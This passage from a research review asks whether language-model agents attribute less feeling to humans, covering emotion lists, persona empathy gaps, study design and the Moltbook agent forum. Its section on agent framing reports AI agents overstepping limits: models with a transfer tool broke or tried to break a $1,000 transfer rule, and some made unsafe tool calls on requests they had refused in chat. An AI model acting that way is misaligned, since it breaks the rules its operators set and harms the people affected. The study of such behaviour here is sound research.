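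A separate problem is that people can rate groups differently on emotions for reasons unrelated to humanity. This probably happened with the classic list's index of −8.8 for people who ignored distancing rules. People who kept to the rules rated their own group at 73 for fear, loneliness, sadness and nervousness, and the rule-breakers at only 35, but in April 2020 a person who ignored the rules did seem less afraid. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, argue more generally that people may assign emotions to a group because of its situation, for example shame to the disadvantaged and pride to the privileged. People may also credit their own group with secondary emotions because they think it more moral or mature. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues call the evidence on unkind emotions a strong critique.

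The revised list also has weaknesses. Contempt and schadenfreude suggest high status, and Enock and colleagues acknowledge that people might not attribute them to groups such as the homeless, for whom bitterness or envy would be a better test. They also tested only seven outgroups. Participants placed all seven, including the arbitrary one, lower than their own group on a separate scale that showed an ape evolving into a modern human. Enock and colleagues take this as a sign that their experiments would have detected infrahumanization if it had occurred. A defender of dehumanization research could reply that people did see the outgroups as less human and that lists of emotions failed to detect it.

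### Can dehumanization survive without the word lists?

Harriet Over, one of the three researchers behind those experiments, had already criticized dehumanization research more broadly. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) called that critique an attack on a straw man. In the 2026 review, however, Vaes and colleagues conceded that Over had exposed an important weakness, because humanness is too broad for a short list of qualities to capture, and adding a few others might always reverse the result.

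Vaes and colleagues avoid lists by defining dehumanization as a process in which the brain's normal distinction between people and objects fades. Their method measures this without emotion words. Volunteers watch a series of human faces with an occasional face that is 70% doll and 30% human. A rare image that stands out produces an electrical response in the brain that peaks between 250 and 500 milliseconds later. In almost all of their studies, the doll-like face produced a weaker response among outgroup faces than among ingroup faces. They infer that the brain treated the outgroup's faces as more like the doll-like face than it did the ingroup's.

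A preference for flattering words can't produce that result, but unfamiliarity with the faces might. People are worse at telling apart faces of other ethnicities, so a doll among such faces could stand out less for purely visual reasons. But the brain's earlier response, at about 170 milliseconds, distinguished humans from dolls regardless of group, and the size of the later response correlated with a separate, indirect measure of mind attribution. The process account is therefore a reasonable case that dehumanization exists. It doesn't validate the emotion index, because evidence that the brain treats some people more like objects doesn't show that withholding "remorse" measures the same thing.

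*Dehumanization after all* (Vaes, 2023) is a more direct reply, although it concerns character traits. It responds to a companion paper, *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell and colleagues, 2021), and uses the same 60 traits. British participants rated how human and how positive each trait was, and how typical it was of UK nationals and of immigrants. For each participant, Vaes then calculated how closely the typicality ratings followed the humanness ratings, holding positivity constant.

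The traits that participants saw as typical of UK nationals were more human than those they saw as typical of immigrants. The difference was about 0.68 standard deviations when "human" meant unlike other species, and 0.28 when it meant unlike robots. Participants also rated immigrants more positively than UK nationals overall, so favouritism can't easily explain the result. But the underlying correlations were tiny, all below 0.1 on average. Holding positivity constant is also not the same as controlling for kindness, and the challenge about emotions centred on that distinction.

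On balance, the challenge succeeds against the emotion index as researchers have usually calculated it, but the replies leave open the possibility that people dehumanize in ways the index misses. A language model has no brain response to a doll's face, although its activations may offer something comparable. In the meantime, a list of emotions can still be useful if it includes unkind ones. Researchers could also adapt Vaes's method by having each model rate the emotions itself, because a model may not sort them as 60 English speakers did.

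### Personas that read other people's feelings

The closest test on language models measured the intensity of emotions without distinguishing primary from secondary ones. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, gave a model an identity, such as "You are a white person", and a short account of someone else's experience. The model then predicted how intensely that person had felt a named emotion, such as sadness after a series of job rejections, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

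The accounts came from a collection of people's descriptions of 6,050 real events, covering 12 emotions. Hou and colleagues assigned a race or ethnicity, a nationality, or a religion to both the model's persona and the person in the story, and tested every pairing within each category. The event stayed the same across pairings, so a black person's predicted sadness could differ from a white person's only because of the identities.

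They summarized each set of predictions in an empathy gap score, in three steps:

1. Average the predicted intensity over all events for each pairing of persona and person.
2. Standardize these averages, by subtracting their overall mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Subtract the mean for pairings from different groups from the mean for pairings from the same group.

A positive score means that personas predicted stronger feelings for members of their own group. Hou and colleagues shuffled the identities 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time to see what chance could produce. They also tried seven versions of the prompt. The table gives the scores for the default prompt and the average over all versions and categories.

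| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, had a very large gap. The standard deviation of its averages for race or ethnicity was about 15 points, so a score of 1.73 corresponds to roughly 27 points on the 100-point scale. The gap nearly disappeared in Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large. Under the default prompt, it was still larger than expected by chance for race and nationality, but the score for religion was indistinguishable from zero. The religion score fell below −1 under two stricter persona prompts.

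The scores are standardized, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in points. The highest possible score also depends on the number of groups, and is about 3 for the five religions and about 5 for the 21 nationalities. The small model's 1.97 for religion is therefore closer to the maximum than its 2.40 for nationality.

It is also unclear whether the gaps reflect a general tendency in the model or the persona it was told to adopt. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to follow its persona strictly, the gap for nationality rose from 2.40 to as much as 3.78. Among nationalities, the model predicted the weakest feelings when a Palestinian persona judged an Israeli, and a Ukrainian persona also predicted weak feelings in a Russian. Hou and colleagues attribute these results to the history of the conflicts. The model may have been playing a person who lacks sympathy for an enemy, without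 any general tendency to attribute weaker feelings to Israelis or Russians. The distinction matters less to the person affected if the model plays the same role in a real decision, but it matters for predicting when the gap will appear.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. The contrast between the two Llama models suggests that the gap may be smaller in larger models, but one pair is weak evidence for a trend. No published study appears to have repeated the full design on newer models. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 315 user identities that combined culture, age and gender. When culture was the only detail given, all four showed the least empathy towards users from Confucian cultures. However, the models had no group identity of their own,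 so the study didn't test whether they favour an ingroup.

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the persona instead. The much larger Llama 405B became less accurate at recognizing emotions when it adopted a persona, especially a woman or a Black person, so identity still affected how larger models handled emotions. It is unknown whether they still predict weaker feelings for outsiders, because testing that requires varying both the persona's identity and the identity of the person whose feelings the model predicts.

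### When the ingroup is made of AIs

Infrahumanization theory assumes that the ingroup is human and considers itself more human than the outgroup. This assumption doesn't fit a model prompted with "You are one of four AI agents" instead of "You are a white person." An AI agent's ingroup, if it has one, consists of other AIs, which have no obvious claim to a human essence. Developers also commonly train models to deny that AI systems have feelings. Kim and colleagues' small models, for example, attributed more mind to chatbots after the researchers weakened the effect of safety training. An agent will therefore probably rate AI emotions near zero, regardless of how it rates human emotions.

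Suppose that an agent rates secondary emotions at 4 for AIs and 74 for humans, and primary emotions at 5 for AIs and 78 for humans. (The numbers here and in the rest of this section are invented.) The index is (4 − 74) − (5 − 78), or +3. By this measure, the agent infrahumanizes people, although it rates their secondary emotions, such as hope and remorse, 70 points higher than those of its own kind. The index is positive only because the agent attributes slightly more primary than secondary emotion to humans and almost none of either to AIs. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues warn of a similar illusion in studies of people. Stereotypes portray women as emotional, so counting the feelings that people attribute to women can make them look especially human.

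A better comparison keeps the human target the same and changes the model's role:

framing index = (secondary emotions, assistant − agent) − (primary emotions, assistant − agent)

This formula uses only ratings of humans, not of AIs. If the model rates a courier's secondary emotions at 74 when it acts as an assistant and 64 when it acts as an agent, and the courier's primary emotions at 78 and 75, the secondary rating falls by 10 and the primary rating by 3, so the index is 7.

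The average fall matters as much as the index. The split between primary and secondary emotions marks what separates humans from animals, so it suits what Haslam calls animalistic dehumanization. A model that likened couriers to machines, which Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanization, could lower its ratings of their fear as much as its ratings of their nostalgia. If both fell by 20 points, the index would be 0. Haslam's account makes the mechanistic form more likely in a budget meeting, so a study that reported only the index could miss the effect.

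Ratings of AI targets are still useful as a control. If an agent prompt lowers the ratings of humans but not those of AIs, the change is specific to humans, although AI ratings near zero have little room to fall.

Adding a human persona as a third role would connect the results to those of Hou and colleagues, but their standardized score would work badly here because the large difference between the ratings of humans and AIs would inflate the standard deviation. Suppose the human persona rates humans at 70 and AIs at 10, while the agent persona rates humans at 62 and AIs at 10. The same-group average is 40 and the different-group average is 36, a gap of 4 points. The standard deviation is about 28, so the score is only 0.14. That is almost the same as Llama-3.1-70B's average, even though the agent persona rates humans 8 points lower than the human persona does. Researchers should therefore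 report the differences in points.

### A balanced set of emotions

Enock and colleagues' ratings are a good starting point for the list. Ideally, the list would include every combination of pleasant or unpleasant, kind or unkind, and uniquely human or shared with animals. But none of their 54 words is both pleasant and unkind. Even schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, scored only 36 for pleasantness. Without that combination, six sets of four emotions are possible. The numbers are average ratings from 0 to 100.

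| Type of emotion | Emotions | Human uniqueness | Pleasantness | Sociality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human, kind | Nostalgia, optimism, humility, hope | 80 | 72 | 69 |
| Uniquely human, neutral | Disillusion, regret, melancholy, remorse | 77 | 29 | 48 |
| Uniquely human, unkind | Arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt, scorn | 78 | 28 | 27 |
| Shared, kind | Tenderness, surprise, friendliness, contentment | 59 | 75 | 71 |
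| Shared, neutral | Fear, loneliness, sadness, nervousness | 54 | 22 | 47 |
| Shared, unkind | Hostility, irritation, anger, disgust | 59 | 20 | 24 |

Five of the sets are the ones Enock and colleagues used. In the shared, kind set, surprise and contentment replace happiness and love, which would have made the set 15 points more pleasant than its uniquely human counterpart. The other differences in pleasantness between matching sets are below 10 points. Some of the words are awkward, since arrogance and friendliness are arguably traits rather than emotions. "Shared" here means only that people think animals feel the emotion about as much as humans do.

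The framing index can then be calculated separately for kind, neutral and unkind emotions. If agent framing leads a model to infrahumanize people, the index should be positive for all three, because the model would attribute both less hope and less contempt to a courier. If the framing only makes the model less favorable toward couriers, its ratings of hope should fall and its ratings of contempt should rise. Those two changes could cancel out in an average over kind and unkind emotions alone, leaving an index near zero, so a single total is not enough.

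A test of intensity like the one by Hou and colleagues can use the same emotions, but it needs new events because some of theirs, such as receiving dozens of job rejections, make little sense for an AI. A client throwing out a week's work or a colleague taking credit for a solution could happen to either a human or an AI. Each event has to fit the emotion the model is rating and have the same wording for both targets.

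Refusals also need different treatment. Hou and colleagues excluded events that a model refused to rate, which is reasonable when refusals are rare. But an agent may often reply that an AI feels nothing and give no number. Dropping those replies would make its ratings of AIs look too high, because only the cases where it granted an AI some feeling would remain. Counting them as zeros would treat a trained disclaimer as a measurement. It is safest to report how often the model refuses in each role and to base the main comparison on its ratings of humans.

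## What changes when a model is told it is one agent among others

A fall in a model's ratings of a courier is informative only if researchers know which difference between the two prompts caused it. The sentence "You are one of four AI agents that divide the company's cash" places the model among other AIs, but it also gives the model a new job, a goal, colleagues and perhaps the power to send payments.

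### The parts of agent framing

Agent framing has at least five parts, and researchers can vary each while holding the others constant.

| Part | Assistant prompt | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Answers couriers' questions | Manages the company's cash |
| Whom it works with | Nobody | Three colleagues who send messages |
| Partner label | The other party is a human | The other parties are AIs |
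| Goal | Help whoever asks | The team must end the month with money in the bank |
| Task and tools | Write a reply | Rank invoices and send payments |

The partner label is separate from whom the model actually works with, because the same three streams of messages could be labelled "human colleagues" or "AI agents". Experiments on other questions suggest that several parts of this setup can each change a model's behaviour on their own.

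The clearest change in behavior comes from giving a model tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to transfer money under a rule that forbade transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around the limit. The prompts and rules stayed the same, but in one condition the models could only write, while in the others they had a working transfer tool. When it could only write, Llama never suggested breaking the rule. With the tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment.

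A model without a tool can't transfer anything, so that comparison is between what a model proposed in writing and what it did with the tool. Mistral's results also varied by type of request. When the prompt described an emergency, it proposed breaking the rule in 18% of its written answers, and with the tool it broke the rule or tried to in 18% of cases.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) found a similar gap with harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Five models received each request in plain chat and again with tools available. Of the requests each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The prompts in the tool condition also named particular tools, so the wording changed too. Neither experiment involved other agents. An agent prompt that includes tools could therefore make a model treat couriers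 worse even if the model works alone and its view of couriers stays the same.

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents also misbehaved more often when the prompt stated their goal explicitly (70.3% of cases) than when it left the goal implicit (44.2%). With an explicit goal, the rate fell to 57.6% if the agent was liable for the consequences and rose to 76.9% if the user was. A budget agent usually has an explicit target, and someone else bears the cost of a late payment.

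The presence of other agents seems to have a separate effect, though it is harder to isolate. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* found that groups accepted harm more than solo models did in dilemmas about hurting someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. It found no significant change in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds. But the groups were also instructed to work towards a shared judgment, while a solo model just gave its own. A better control would have one model argue both sides with itself for six rounds. Further questionnaires linked the shift to weaker sensitivity to moral rules in some models and to greater impartiality between people in others. Either change could occur without the model attributing less suffering to the victim.

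The effect of a partner label can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so the pair does best if both give everything, but each player earns more by keeping its points. The prompt referred to the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. It also told each model to pursue the collective good, told it to maximize its own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

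When GPT-4o had the selfish instruction and Claude Sonnet 4 the neutral one, naming the opponent "GPT-4o" raised GPT-4o's contribution by about 2.2 points per round. In a second study with reworded prompts, the same label lowered it by 0.4 points. The second study also dropped the request for reasoning and the reminders of the rules in every round, so the new wording may not be the only cause of the reversal. Testing one version of a prompt is therefore not enough to establish even the direction of a label's effect. Both labels described an AI, so the game doesn't show how a human label would compare.

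### Controls for the wording

Agent prompts tend to be long because they have to describe colleagues, tools and a goal. For a fair comparison, the assistant prompt should be about as long and detailed. For example, it could describe three other help desks and their opening hours without making the model part of a team.

Even small details of format need to match in both prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. If the agent prompt uses bullet points and the assistant prompt uses paragraphs, the difference in ratings could come from that formatting.

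In Metzgar's partner-label experiment, described below, the main prompt told the model that it was speaking to "a human" or "an AI". To control for the mere presence of these words, another prompt included them but told the model that they were its code word for the session. If the word "human" alone made human-sounding text more likely, the control prompt should have had some of the same effect.

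The codeword can't separate being an AI from belonging to a group. That requires a "person among people" condition, in which the model plays one of four people who divide the company's cash. The task, the tools and the courier stay the same. Suppose that an assistant rates how much a small slight can hurt the courier at 7.1 out of 10, and that the model gives the following ratings when it divides the cash. (All the numbers are invented.)

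| The model's role | Working alone | In a team of four |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| A person | 6.9 | 6.1 |

The rating falls by 1.2 points from the assistant to the AI agent in a team. The role, goal, task and tools account for 0.3 points of this, since that drop appears even when the AI agent works alone. Joining a team lowers the rating by another 0.9 points for an AI, but also by 0.8 points for a person, so only 0.1 points would be specific to being an AI among AIs. A researcher who had compared only the assistant with the team of AI agents might have attributed all 1.2 points to AI solidarity.

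The person condition isn't perfectly neutral, since the model may imitate a stereotype of a finance manager. Using several kinds of person, such as a shop owner, a treasurer and a charity worker, would make the comparison depend less on that stereotype.

### A thousand answers are not a thousand participants

When a researcher asks a model the same question a thousand times, all the answers come from the same trained model, so they shouldn't be treated like answers from a thousand people. They show how much that model's answers vary by chance, but not what a different model would answer or how the same model would respond to a differently worded prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts or separate runs, rather than on the raw number of responses.

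Psychologists made a similar mistake long before language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) revives a 1973 warning about the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experimenter tests many people on a task using some nouns and verbs, and finds that they do clearly better with nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds an equally clear advantage for verbs. Neither can fix the problem by recruiting more people, because each has tested only one set of words and wants to generalize to all nouns and verbs.

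In a study of agent framing, the prompts are the words. The standard error of the average effect has two sources:

standard error = √(variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings + variance between answers ÷ total number of answers)

Suppose the true effect of agent framing varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the difference between one answer given as an agent and one given as an assistant has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one wording and 1,000 pairs of answers, the standard error is 0.50 points. If the same 1,000 pairs are split evenly among 20 wordings, it is 0.12. A researcher who used one wording and treated all 1,000 pairs as independent would report a standard error of 0.05, which is ten times too small for a claim about agent framing in general.

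Gupta and colleagues handled a similar problem by sorting the 384 harmful requests per model into 128 clusters and resampling whole clusters to estimate uncertainty. Twenty wordings can support a claim about one model, but a claim about language models in general also requires testing several models.

### Conversations with partners labelled human or AI

Two sets of simulated conversations come closest to isolating the effect of the partner label. In *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, GPT-3.5-turbo played 50 "participants" in 2,000 conversations. The prompt labelled each partner as human or AI, but all the partners were identical language models. Any consistent difference between the human-labelled and AI-labelled conversations must therefore come from the label or from how the conversation developed after it.

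The model used more mental-state language with partners labelled human. It also asked them more questions, was more polite and used more small expressions that keep a conversation going. With partners labelled AI, it wrote more words and was more positive.

Metzgar describes a parallel set, also of 2,000 conversations, with Llama-2-13B-Chat. Each of 50 "participants" had one conversation on each of 40 topics, with five turns per conversation. Seventeen of 23 measures of the model's language and conversation differed significantly by label, while none did with the codeword control. If the label had no effect, about one of the 23 should reach significance by chance. Some measures overlap, since the total number of discourse markers includes several kinds that Metzgar also counts separately, but overlap can't explain the difference between 17 and 0.

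In a companion experiment, 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations while in a brain scanner. They too were always talking to an AI, whatever label their partner was given. The table shows which label went with more of each feature.

| Feature | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-13B-Chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state language | Human | Human | AI |
| Questions | Human | Human | No overall difference |
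| Positive sentiment | AI | AI | No difference |
| Politeness | Human | AI | No difference |
| Number of words | AI | No difference | Human |

Both models used more mental-state language and asked more questions when their partner was labeled human. These results are more credible than the one for politeness, where the models changed in opposite directions. People, however, used more mental-state language with partners they believed to be AIs, so using more of it does not necessarily mean attributing more mind to the partner. A person may ask a chatbot what it thinks or wants because they doubt that it thinks or wants anything.

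The label prompts included names such as Rebecca or Gregory for humans and ChatGPT or GPT-4 for AIs, while the codeword control used only "a human" or "an AI", so some of the difference could also come from associations with the names. Pairing "Rebecca" with "an AI" in some conversations would test this.

Metzgar raises a broader concern that the models may have learned that text about humans tends to contain more questions, without using any organized picture of a partner's mind. A probe could read the partner label from Llama's activations, but that alone doesn't settle whether the model had such a picture.

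Both models date from 2023 and are several generations old, and the Llama experiments are still in progress. No current model appears to have been tested the same way. The 50 "participants" in each set are repeated runs of one model, so they provide little evidence of how widely the pattern holds.

Even if the result holds for current models, it applies to only one part of agent framing. Both sets varied whom the model was talking to, and neither measured how the model rated an absent third person. A budget agent that exchanges messages all day with partners labelled AI might use less mental-state language in general. It would then sound colder when discussing the courier, even if its view of the courier had not changed.

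### Ingroups and narrowed attention

Five explanations could account for an effect of agent framing, or for its absence. One is that the model treats other AIs as its ingroup. Wang and colleagues argue that models learn the human habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them" from their training text, and that even an arbitrary boundary can trigger it. When a team of AI agents decides when to pay a human, there is already a boundary between the agents and the human.

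If this explanation is right, the courier's ratings should fall and the fellow agents' ratings should rise. The effect should also depend on team membership, so putting the courier on the team and moving one of the AIs off it should at least partly reverse the pattern. If the ratings still depended on who was human and who was an AI, the model would be identifying with AIs in general and not just with its teammates.

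Another explanation is narrowed attention. A model ranking invoices may write about balances and due dates because the task requires them, and omit the courier's worry as it would any other irrelevant detail. If so, the task should reduce unprompted mentions of feelings equally for a lone agent, an agent in a team and a person in the same job. The agent's ratings may hardly change, though, because asking how much the courier can worry draws attention to the worry.

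Narrowed attention is the first explanation to rule out, because there were large changes in behaviour in the experiments on tools and goals even without a team. Those experiments did not measure attention, however, and an agent that breaks a transfer limit could be fully attentive to the people affected. A direct test would be to add one sentence to the invoice table saying that the courier's rent is due on Friday. If narrowed attention is the cause, that sentence should remove much of the difference between the agent and the assistant.

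### When machines make people seem less human

The other two explanations that involve machines, assimilation and contrast, come from research on people. Assimilation means that two things seem more alike when considered together. For example, thinking about a politician in a scandal can lower people's trust in politicians in general. Contrast means that considering two things together makes them seem more different. A model surrounded by AI agents might similarly rate humans as more like machines (assimilation) or as more distinctively human (contrast).

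In *AI induced dehumanization*, consumer researchers Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested these effects on people in five preregistered experiments. In the first, 195 participants read the same description of the humanoid robot Atlas and watched it either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They were also more supportive of replacing workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their support averaged 3.04, against 2.64 in the parkour group.

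The reversal appeared in a further experiment with 451 participants. It used the same two videos, but half the participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. All participants then rated how much people in general lack human qualities, with higher scores meaning more dehumanization.

| Description of the robot | Dancing | Parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
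| Superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Seeing the robot dance led participants to dehumanize people more when its abilities were comparable to a person's, but less when they were far beyond a person's. Kim and McGill argue that the effect depends on whether observers put the robot in the same mental category as people. They include a robot that seems fairly human, which makes people seem more like robots. They exclude one with X-ray vision, and people seem more human by comparison. The reversal also counts against the idea that people simply feel outclassed by machines, since the more capable robot should then have increased dehumanization more.

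Next, 651 people read about one of three AI programs. One was a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, another made medical diagnoses, and the third summarized surveys. Only the therapist increased mechanistic dehumanization, which means seeing people as cold and machine-like. The average score was 3.13 for people who read about the therapist, 2.84 for the diagnosis program, and 2.77 for the survey program. Animalistic dehumanization did not differ significantly. The diagnosis program raised ratings of the AI's agency but not of its experience, so it seems that machines have to appear to feel, not just think, to have this effect.

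The final two experiments involved real money. In one, 280 participants read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions, then rated AIs and an average person on a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read about emotionally skilled AI rated AIs higher, at 41 instead of 27, and the average person lower, at 78 instead of 83. After reading an article about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of this group chose to enter a draw for an Amazon gift card instead of a Costco one, compared with 52% of the other group. In the other experiment, 331 participants could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff. About 37% donated after reading about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant, compared with about 50% after reading about one that summarized customers' details.

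The effects on how people saw other people were small. Ratings of the average person dropped by less than six points out of 100, and several of the p-values lay between 0.02 and 0.04. Kim and McGill randomly assigned what participants read about AI, so they could show that the reading affected participants' choices. But they measured how human other people seemed rather than manipulating it, so the evidence that this change led to the choices is correlational.

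*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports a more mixed effect in another experiment on people. After reading a language model's responses, participants rated their own agency and experience higher than before, but considered both less uniquely human.

No one appears to have tested whether language models show assimilation or contrast. If they respond as Kim and McGill's participants did, the usual budget team is unlikely to produce assimilation. Its agents calculate and negotiate but aren't described as having feelings, which makes them more like the diagnosis program than the therapist. Contrast becomes more likely if the prompt adds that they can check ten thousand invoices a second. Assimilation would be more likely with a team of warm, emotionally perceptive agents, such as those companies build for customer care.

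### A trained norm, and how to tell the explanations apart

The last explanation is that training has given models a norm of regard for humans, which keeps the ratings from falling. Wang and colleagues propose such a norm to explain their agents' equal treatment of humans, and argue that it operates only when the agent believes the other party is human. The fairly stable ratings of humans in Kim and colleagues' small models are consistent with such a norm, but may have other causes.

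A norm against giving humans low mind ratings can make negative results hard to interpret. If the courier's ratings stay the same under an agent prompt, the framing may have no effect, or the norm may cancel its effect. Hiding the fact that the courier is human could distinguish the two. For example, the invoice could come from "payee C-4471", which might be a person or a company. An ambiguous payee will probably get lower ratings under any prompt, so the model also has to rate the same payee under an assistant prompt. If the agent prompt produces lower ratings than the assistant prompt only when the payee is ambiguous, a norm is probably keeping the ratings of recognizable humans from falling.

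That possibility matters because real ledgers often look like this. A norm that depends on recognizing a person may do little to help a courier listed only as an account number.

| Explanation | Courier's ratings in an AI team | Fellow agents' ratings | A test that singles it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as ingroup | Fall | Rise | Putting the courier on the team removes the fall |
| Narrowed attention | Little change, but fewer unprompted mentions of feelings | Little change | A lone agent with the same task shows the same pattern |
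| Assimilation | Fall, mostly in experience | Rise | Describing the agents as emotionally perceptive increases the fall |
| Contrast | Rise | Stay the same or fall | Describing the agents as superhuman increases the rise |
| Trained norm | No change | No clear prediction | Hiding that the courier is human produces a fall |

More than one explanation may be right. A norm could hide an ingroup effect, and assimilation and contrast could cancel each other out if some of the agents seem human and others don't. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence against any of them, and the tests in the last column are more informative.

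### What agents wrote about humans on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there, and their human owners are supposed to take part only through them. Within days, screenshots of manifestos against humanity spread around the world. They seemed to show what agents say to each other about people.

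Most posts did not resemble the manifestos. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. A keyword search found 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. Together these made up about a tenth of all posts. Average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as the site grew, but that figure covers all topics, not just humans.

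Hostile posts attracted attention far out of proportion to their number. The highest-scoring post, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the data. But votes are a poor guide to what agents favoured, because another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concluded that people were behind most of the posts that went viral. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. An owner who tells an agent to post interrupts this schedule. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Values below 0.5 suggested an agent running on its own, and values above 1 suggested human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to classify, about 27% fell in the autonomous range and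 37% in the human-prompted range.

Li then traced six viral themes, including machine consciousness, a lobster religion and hostility to humans, to the first agent that posted about each. None of these agents was clearly autonomous. Three posted at irregular intervals, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify. Other evidence points to human involvement. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. Zhang and colleagues noticed that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

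Li's evidence is weaker for the hostile posts than for some of the other themes. The first agent to post a manifesto was the one in between, with a value of 0.88. Li also points out that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But the agents that returned first were mostly those with irregular rhythms, which Li takes as a sign of human control. If people were writing the manifestos, we might expect the manifestos to have returned early too. The drop could also mean that interest in the joke had faded.

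People also contributed to some of the friendliness, though less directly. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Li traced it to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. If the keyword search counted phrases like this as pro-human, the ratio of 21 to 1 partly measures how well agents followed that suggestion.

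Counting friendly and hostile posts wouldn't show how much mind the agents attributed to humans. People can love a goldfish without thinking it plans ahead, and an agent that writes fondly about "my human" may be describing a person with hopes and worries or only a source of tasks. But an agent that writes a manifesto accusing humans of greed and cruelty attributes plenty of agency to them, because only someone who can choose can be cruel. Telling these apart would require reading how the posts describe what humans feel, remember and intend. It would also require having the same models, acting as assistants, write about the same people, since a warm post on Moltbook might still be colder than what the model would have written in a private chat.

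## How models divide resources between agents and humans

A late payment costs the courier money, unlike a friendly or hostile post about humans. An agent could write fondly about "my human" and still pay the courier late. Experiments in which models divide points or choose between sellers are closer to the courier's situation. Several of them adapt a task that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel devised around 1970 to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group.

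### The minimal group task

In Tajfel's task, the experimenter sorts people into arbitrary groups, such as A and B. Each person then divides points between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to, and keeps none of the points. The allocator picks one column from a matrix, and each column shows how many points the two recipients would get. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Column (invented points) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
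|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the allocator's group | 10 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Member of the other group | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

Choosing column 3 signals fairness, because both people get 12 points. Column 2 favours the ingroup member, who gets 15, the most available, while the outsider gets 6. Column 1 is worst for the outsider, who gets nothing. It also gives the ingroup member five points fewer than column 2, so it is a strange choice for someone who only wants to help the ingroup. An allocator who picks it is giving up ingroup points to keep points away from the outsider. Column 5 has the largest total, 30 points, and would suit someone who ignores groups and wants to hand out as many points as possible.

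Some allocators may prefer a certain column regardless of the recipients' groups, so the experimenter also presents pairs of recipients from the same group. Favouritism is the difference between choices for mixed pairs and choices for same-group pairs. People often favour the ingroup member even though they know only each recipient's group.

### Sixty-four agents and a group of humans

Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In one setting, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them in the prompt that the other group was all human, though no real people took part.

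Each matrix had 13 columns. Column 7 treated both recipients about equally, and lower columns gave more to the ingroup member and less to the outsider. The three families of matrix differed in how much the outsider lost relative to the ingroup member's gain. In the double-penalty family, the outsider typically lost four points for every two that the ingroup member gained. In the equal-penalty family, the loss matched the gain, and in the half-penalty family, the outsider lost about two points for every four gained. The table shows the average column that agents chose for mixed pairs.

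| Matrix family | Both groups are agents | Other group described as human |
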